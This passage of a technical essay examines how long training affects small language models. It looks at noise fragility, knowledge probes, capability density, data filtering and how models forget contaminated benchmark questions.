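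The method of tuning matters too. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment and saw the same decline with ordinary instruction tuning. When they instead shifted the training data gradually from pretraining text to instruction data, performance held steady or improved as pretraining got longer, and the best result on one of the two instruction datasets came from the most heavily trained checkpoint. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout also helped. Overtrained models are therefore less tolerant of an abrupt change in training data, but not necessarily harder to adapt.

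### Why growing damage fits both views

Even where training on more text makes a model more fragile, the added fragility alone isn't enough to tell how the model stores what it knows. As an invented example, suppose a model has ten skills, each of which lowers the loss by 0.01, and a disturbance has a 30 percent chance of breaking any given part of the model. If each skill has its own part, the disturbance raises the loss by 10 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.03 on average. If all ten skills depend on one shared part, the average increase is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, the same amount. If further training adds ten more skills, either as ten new parts or as ten new uses of the shared part, the average increase doubles to 0.06 in both cases.

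Kumar and colleagues include a version of the second case in their appendix on why sensitivity grows, which they label speculative. In some simple settings, networks learn complicated functions by building on simpler ones learned earlier. If language models do the same, features that appear late in a long run would depend on basic features from early training, and noise that damaged the basic features would also damage the later ones. This explanation is much closer to the sharing view than to their suggestion about compressed information.

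Weight growth could also increase the damage without changing how the model stores knowledge. In the rounding example, if the largest weight grows from 0.7 to 1.4, the levels lie 0.2 apart and the typical rounding error doubles for every weight in the group. A single outlier could do this, and Kumar and colleagues used fairly strong weight decay partly to guard against it. But weight growth would not easily explain the noise experiments, because Springer and colleagues set the size of the noise based on the starting weights. Growth during training would therefore have made the noise smaller relative to the weights.

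In the ten-skill example, a disturbance breaks all ten skills about 6 times in a million if each skill relies on a separate part of the model, and 30 times in 100 if they all rely on one shared part. It would therefore help to also measure the pattern of damage across tasks, which an average over web text or a set of benchmarks hides.

To measure it, researchers could add noise to the same checkpoint hundreds of times, using a new random draw each time, and record the accuracy on each task. The tasks should include related ones, such as addition in digits, in English words and in program code, and unrelated ones, such as verb agreement and capital cities. Researchers could then repeat the test on checkpoints trained on about 20 to several thousand tokens per parameter to see how the pattern changes.

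| Reason for growing damage | Related tasks | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks rely on shared mechanisms | Fail together more and more often | Mostly fail independently |
| More separate rules share the same weights | Fail together about as often as unrelated tasks | Fail together more and more often, in accidental combinations |
| Sharper loss surface or larger weights | Lose more accuracy, in the same pattern as before | Lose more accuracy, in the same pattern as before |

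Two controls would remove most of the effect of sharpness. The first is to take every checkpoint from the constant-rate part of a run and give each an identical cooldown, as in the 160-million-parameter experiment. The second is to adjust the noise until it reduces each checkpoint's performance on ordinary text by the same amount. A model that is merely sharper would then need less noise but would show the same pattern of failures as the others.

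Noise in the parts of a model that serve nearly every task, such as its embeddings, makes all tasks fail together. The useful measure is therefore how much more often related tasks fail together than unrelated ones. It would also help to disturb small groups of neurons as well as all the weights, because Li and Subramani found that large blocks of a model serve even unrelated tasks, while individual neurons are much more specific.

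Instruction tuning offers a second version of the test. Researchers could tune a model on addition in English words alone and check whether its addition in digits changes too. Digit addition would change if the model used a shared adder, and would mostly stay the same if it used separate rules. Patil and colleagues did something similar with image classifiers, where they knew in advance which layers two tasks could share. When they only shuffled the labels, only the last layer needed to change. Gradual tuning did concentrate the change there, but abrupt tuning altered the whole network more evenly. Abrupt tuning could therefore make separate parts of a language model look connected, so this version of the test needs gradual tuning.

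If several formats failed together, that would not show that the shared part is general, because damage to the narrow rules that Naganna and colleagues found would have the same effect. The same checkpoints would also need to be tested on larger numbers than the training text usually contains.

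## What released small models know and can do

Limited capacity should affect a model's knowledge and skills differently, because a model has to store each fact separately, whereas one procedure can cover a whole skill such as addition. If long training leads small models to develop shared mechanisms, they should become more skilled for their size while storing few additional facts. Released models show roughly this pattern, but their developers changed much else besides the length of training.

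### Facts and model size

Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI built *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a set of 1,400 factual questions, to measure how much a model knows. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using a series of six increasingly capable models, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it and the second does not. The first tier includes the capital of Norway, the second the composer of the Enigma Variations, and the fifth the founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six models could answer.

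Li dropped 89 questions, mostly because of ambiguous names, and scored 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and size alone explained 91 percent of the variation between models. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights on each token, accuracy followed the total number of weights more closely than the number in use, which suggests that facts are spread across all the weights.

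Models don't seem to learn the facts about a subject together. For the most prominent places and institutions in the test, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time on average but the right founding or opening year only 47 percent of the time. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 percent. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages repeat the name of a famous bridge, but few mention the year it opened.

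In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on size when they asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. Software checked whether each reference existed and had the right details. Smith co-founded the company that makes the software, but the other four authors tested it against human reviewers, who agreed with 94 percent of its ratings.

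Among 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references they produced rose with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.79). Models also did better on topics with more published work, but by the fitted formula, a topic needs about 1,600 times as many papers to match the gain from making the model ten times larger. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for those recalled by the 405-billion-parameter version.

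Llama models scored above the common trend, and Gemma and Qwen models scored below it. Smith and colleagues suggest that training procedures or data selection explain these differences.

### Facts and training length

Li's fitted line allows a rough check on whether longer training adds facts. It gives the size at which a typical open model would reach a given score. If this implied size exceeds a model's actual size, the model stores more facts than expected. The table covers models with known training token counts.

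| Model | Tokens per parameter | Implied size divided by actual size | Correct answers in the second tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 1.6 | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,900 | 2.1 | 96% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | 0.6 | 48% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 6,500 | 1.4 | 80% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 11,100 | 5.1 | 54% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 14,800 | 1.4 | 23% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 22,200 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 60,000 | 0.2 | 20% |

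These eight models show no sign that training on more tokens per parameter adds facts. The model with the highest ratio, Qwen3 0.6B, has the least factual knowledge for its size. The two Llama 3 models come closest to a fair comparison because Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens. The smaller one had nine times the ratio and did only slightly better for its size.

SmolLM2 360M's score in the seventh tier is misleadingly high. It got 18 percent right, close to the 20 percent of OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.5 and more than its own 13 percent in the third tier. Li attributes part of the scores in the seventh tier to lucky or partly informed guesses. In the second tier, where guessing matters less, SmolLM2 360M scores between the smaller and larger SmolLM2 models, as expected from its size.

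Differences between developers are larger than any effect of training length. SmolLM2 135M answered more second-tier questions than Qwen3 0.6B, which is more than four times as large and was trained on four times as many tokens per parameter. The questions are in English, which favours models trained mostly on English text. Refusals count as wrong answers, so the scores understate the knowledge of models tuned to be cautious.

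The test of scholarly references supports the same conclusion. Qwen3 8B trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter if it went through Alibaba's 36-trillion-token dataset once, more than twice as many as Llama 3 8B. But it invented most of its references. Its 236 answers used only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

Small models may have reached a storage limit, but the known limits are surprisingly high. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that a model can store 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.7 billion parameters could in principle hold about 380 million founding years, which take about 9 bits each. SmolLM2 1.7B nevertheless got only 17 percent of the third tier right, which includes the date of the Battle of Hastings.

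That estimate holds for facts that a model sees many times, but many facts in web text appear rarely, and the same weights also have to handle grammar, style and everything else. The missing facts could therefore be due to too little repetition or interference from other text, and not necessarily to a lack of room.

### Skill per parameter

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) proposed capability density as a measure of a model's ability relative to its size. It is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the model's test scores, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. For example, a 2-billion-parameter model that scores the same as a 4-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

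To find the reference size, the researchers trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They fitted a loss law to how well these models predicted the answers to test questions. Most of the models did no better than guessing on the test, so the researchers used stronger open models to fit a second curve from loss to test score. With both curves, they could convert any score into a loss, and that loss into a reference size.

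Xiao and colleagues applied this measure to 29 open models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density among released models doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they call the Densing Law. Li quotes 3.5 months from a later version of the paper. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral 7B, which came out four months earlier and is nearly three times as large. Xiao and colleagues note that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models.

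Li tested whether the same law holds for facts. If it did, accuracy on the factual questions should rise by 1.29 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by 0.13 points a month (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to +0.33), which is far below the prediction and not clearly different from zero.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis for the first version of Li's paper in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not, and that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting these problems cut the estimated size of the top commercial models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The flat trend for facts held in every variation they tried.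 They also point out that the Densing Law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts.

Li made the same comparison with developers' published scores on four well-known tests. The table shows how much these scores rose each month among open models of the same size.

| Test | What it asks for | Monthly gain at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short facts | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.58 points |
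| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions that need more reasoning | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 1.99 points |

Scores have risen faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. The SimpleQA evidence comes from only ten models, and developers rarely publish these scores for their smallest models. The table is therefore better evidence about models with tens of billions of parameters than about those with a few hundred million.

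The flat trend for facts might seem to count against the sharing view, because merging separate rules into shared mechanisms would free weights that could hold more facts. Li similarly divides a model's weights into portions for facts, procedures and language, and argues that better training shrinks the last two.

But the gain in facts could be too small to notice. Suppose facts take up half of a model's weights and sharing raises this to three quarters (both figures are invented). The model could then store 1.5 times as many facts, but by Li's line its accuracy would rise by only about 3 points. The confidence interval includes a rise of up to 11 points over the 33 months of the study. The data rule out the roughly 600-fold gain that the Densing Law would imply for that period, but not a modest amount of freed capacity.

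### Overtraining, better data and larger teachers

Longer training increases capability density almost by definition, because Xiao and colleagues assume that every reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The loss law from Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of this effect. Under this law, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens has an avoidable loss of 0.332. A reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens has a data term of 0.085, so its size term must be 0.247 to match. That takes about 2.9 billion parameters, or 1.7 times as many, so the density is 1.7.

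Even unlimited training text would raise this model's density only to about 2.6. At one doubling every 3.3 months, the trend produces the same increase in less than five months. The estimate is rough because the law predicts loss on web text, not test scores. But overtraining alone probably explains only a small part of the trend, which Xiao and colleagues followed from 2023 to late 2024.

The gains more likely come from better data. Ben Allal and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter network separately on 350 billion tokens (about 200 per parameter) from each of two filtered web collections. The network trained on FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages, scored 37.5 percent on MMLU and 57.5 percent on the ARC science questions, compared with 35.5 and 53.5 percent for the one trained on DCLM. The DCLM network scored 2.2 and 3.9 points higher on two tests of everyday reasoning.

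To compare mathematics datasets, the SmolLM2 developers took a checkpoint that had trained on 3 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, 60 billion of them from the dataset under test. Those 60 billion tokens amount to only 35 per parameter. The model solved 10 percent of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on OpenWebMath, and 14 percent after training on a larger dataset, InfiMM-WebMath. The developers then built their own dataset, FineMath, from pages that show step-by-step solutions. Training on its strictest subset gave roughly twice the GSM8K score of InfiMM-WebMath and six times its score on harder competition problems.

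Filtering helped with code too. The researchers kept 21.8 billion of 50.6 billion tokens of Python, choosing educational and well-documented files. With the same amount of training, the filtered code raised the score on a Python test from 20.7 to 25.6 percent. For C++, the score rose from 16.7 to 24.8 percent.

These comparisons don't show that long training is unnecessary. Ben Allal and colleagues tested mathematics and code on a heavily trained checkpoint because such abilities usually appear only after extensive training. A model with 20 tokens per parameter might gain much less from the same data. But SmolLM2's developers report that the 1.7B model also outperformed Qwen2.5-1.5B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens per parameter.

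Larger models also help produce cleaner data. To build FineMath, the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B rate sample pages, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. SmolLM2's training text included synthetic textbooks. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of text written by larger models, so its share of the gains is unknown.

Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, doesn't reliably raise density. Xiao and colleagues found that models made by pruning and distillation were usually less dense than the models they came from. Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made this way, scored as well on Li's factual questions as a typical model 0.7 times its size. One commenter on the LessWrong check had predicted that a distilled model would store about as many facts as a sufficiently overtrained one, because neither has room for more. Another argued that distillation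 helps mostly because a strong teacher gives the small model much more feedback per answer than reinforcement learning does.

### Forgetting test questions

Scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into the training text, though this is less likely to matter in heavily overtrained models. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025, first posted in 2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on web text to which they had deliberately added questions from seven benchmarks. They compared accuracy on these questions with accuracy on similar questions they had left out.

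A 124-million-parameter model trained at twice Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters scored 18 points higher on questions it had seen 12 times. At 15 times Chinchilla's ratio, there was no measurable difference. Another run included questions only between the first and second Chinchilla-length stretches of training, up to 144 times each, and the advantage was gone after about five more such stretches of new text.

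This happened only when the model trained on new text. When it instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its forgetting levelled off and some advantage remained. Questions whose repetitions were spread evenly through training left a stronger trace than those whose repetitions were clustered near the end.

The researchers also continued training OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B after showing them four benchmarks four times each. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 17 points on average and lost 87 percent of that over the next 13 percent of its remaining training. The smaller model forgot in the same way but in 5.9 times fewer tokens, which matches the ratio of the models' sizes. This supports the Technology Innovation Institute's assumption that a model's memory for individual passages is proportional to its size.

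In a model trained at several hundred times Chinchilla's ratio, a test question that leaked early in training should therefore have little direct effect. Contamination is still possible, because a question copied onto hundreds of web pages would keep reappearing, and the model would have no time to forget one that leaked in the final stage of training. Bordt and colleagues also caution that models may forget random strings and other unique information differently from test questions.

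Forgetting individual examples fits both the sharing view and the packing view. After a model forgets a stored answer, it may solve the question with a general procedure or with a set of rules that other training text keeps reinforcing.

### A small model that reasons but knows little

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed a "cognitive core", a small model that gives up most factual knowledge but can still reason and look facts up when it needs them. The flat trend for facts and the rising scores on reasoning tests make this proposal look attractive. If facts take up a fixed amount of room and reasoning can be compressed, dropping the facts should allow a much smaller model.

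How much smaller a model could be without facts depends on how many weights the facts occupy, which nobody has measured directly. Smith and colleagues found that in three of four model families, recall grew with model size at 54 to 59 percent of a theoretical reference rate. They took this as a sign that models use about half of their parameters for something other than facts. If so, a model without facts would be about half the size of an ordinary one with the same skills. But the reference rate rests on several assumptions, so the estimate is very uncertain.

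The strongest objection to a cognitive core is that reasoning uses facts. A doctor who doesn't know which diseases cause a symptom doesn't know what to look up, and a model asked about a contract needs to have learned that "consideration" is a legal term. Search can supply a missing date more easily than the background needed to tell which date matters. A cognitive core would have to keep a great deal of common knowledge, and it isn't clear which facts it could leave out.

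The proposal also depends on how skills are stored. On the sharing view, a core could be small because a few mechanisms would cover most reasoning. On the packing view, the many rules behind a skill need storage just as facts do, so a smaller core would lose some skills along with facts. Rare skills would probably be lost first, as they were in the small OLMo models that Huang and colleagues trained.

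### Same score, different mechanism

Suppose a model's score on a test of 1,000 arithmetic problems rises from 60 to 75 percent after longer training on better data. The model may have built a more reliable adder that makes fewer mistakes on every type of problem, or it may have learned a few dozen new rules that each solve some problems of one type. Either change could produce the 150 additional correct answers.

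The contrast between facts and skills doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A model that replaces narrow rules with general mechanisms would improve at reasoning without learning more facts. A model whose training text contains more worked solutions would also do so if it replaced seldom-used rules with equally narrow but more useful ones. This second model would also score higher on the tests and look more capable for its size.
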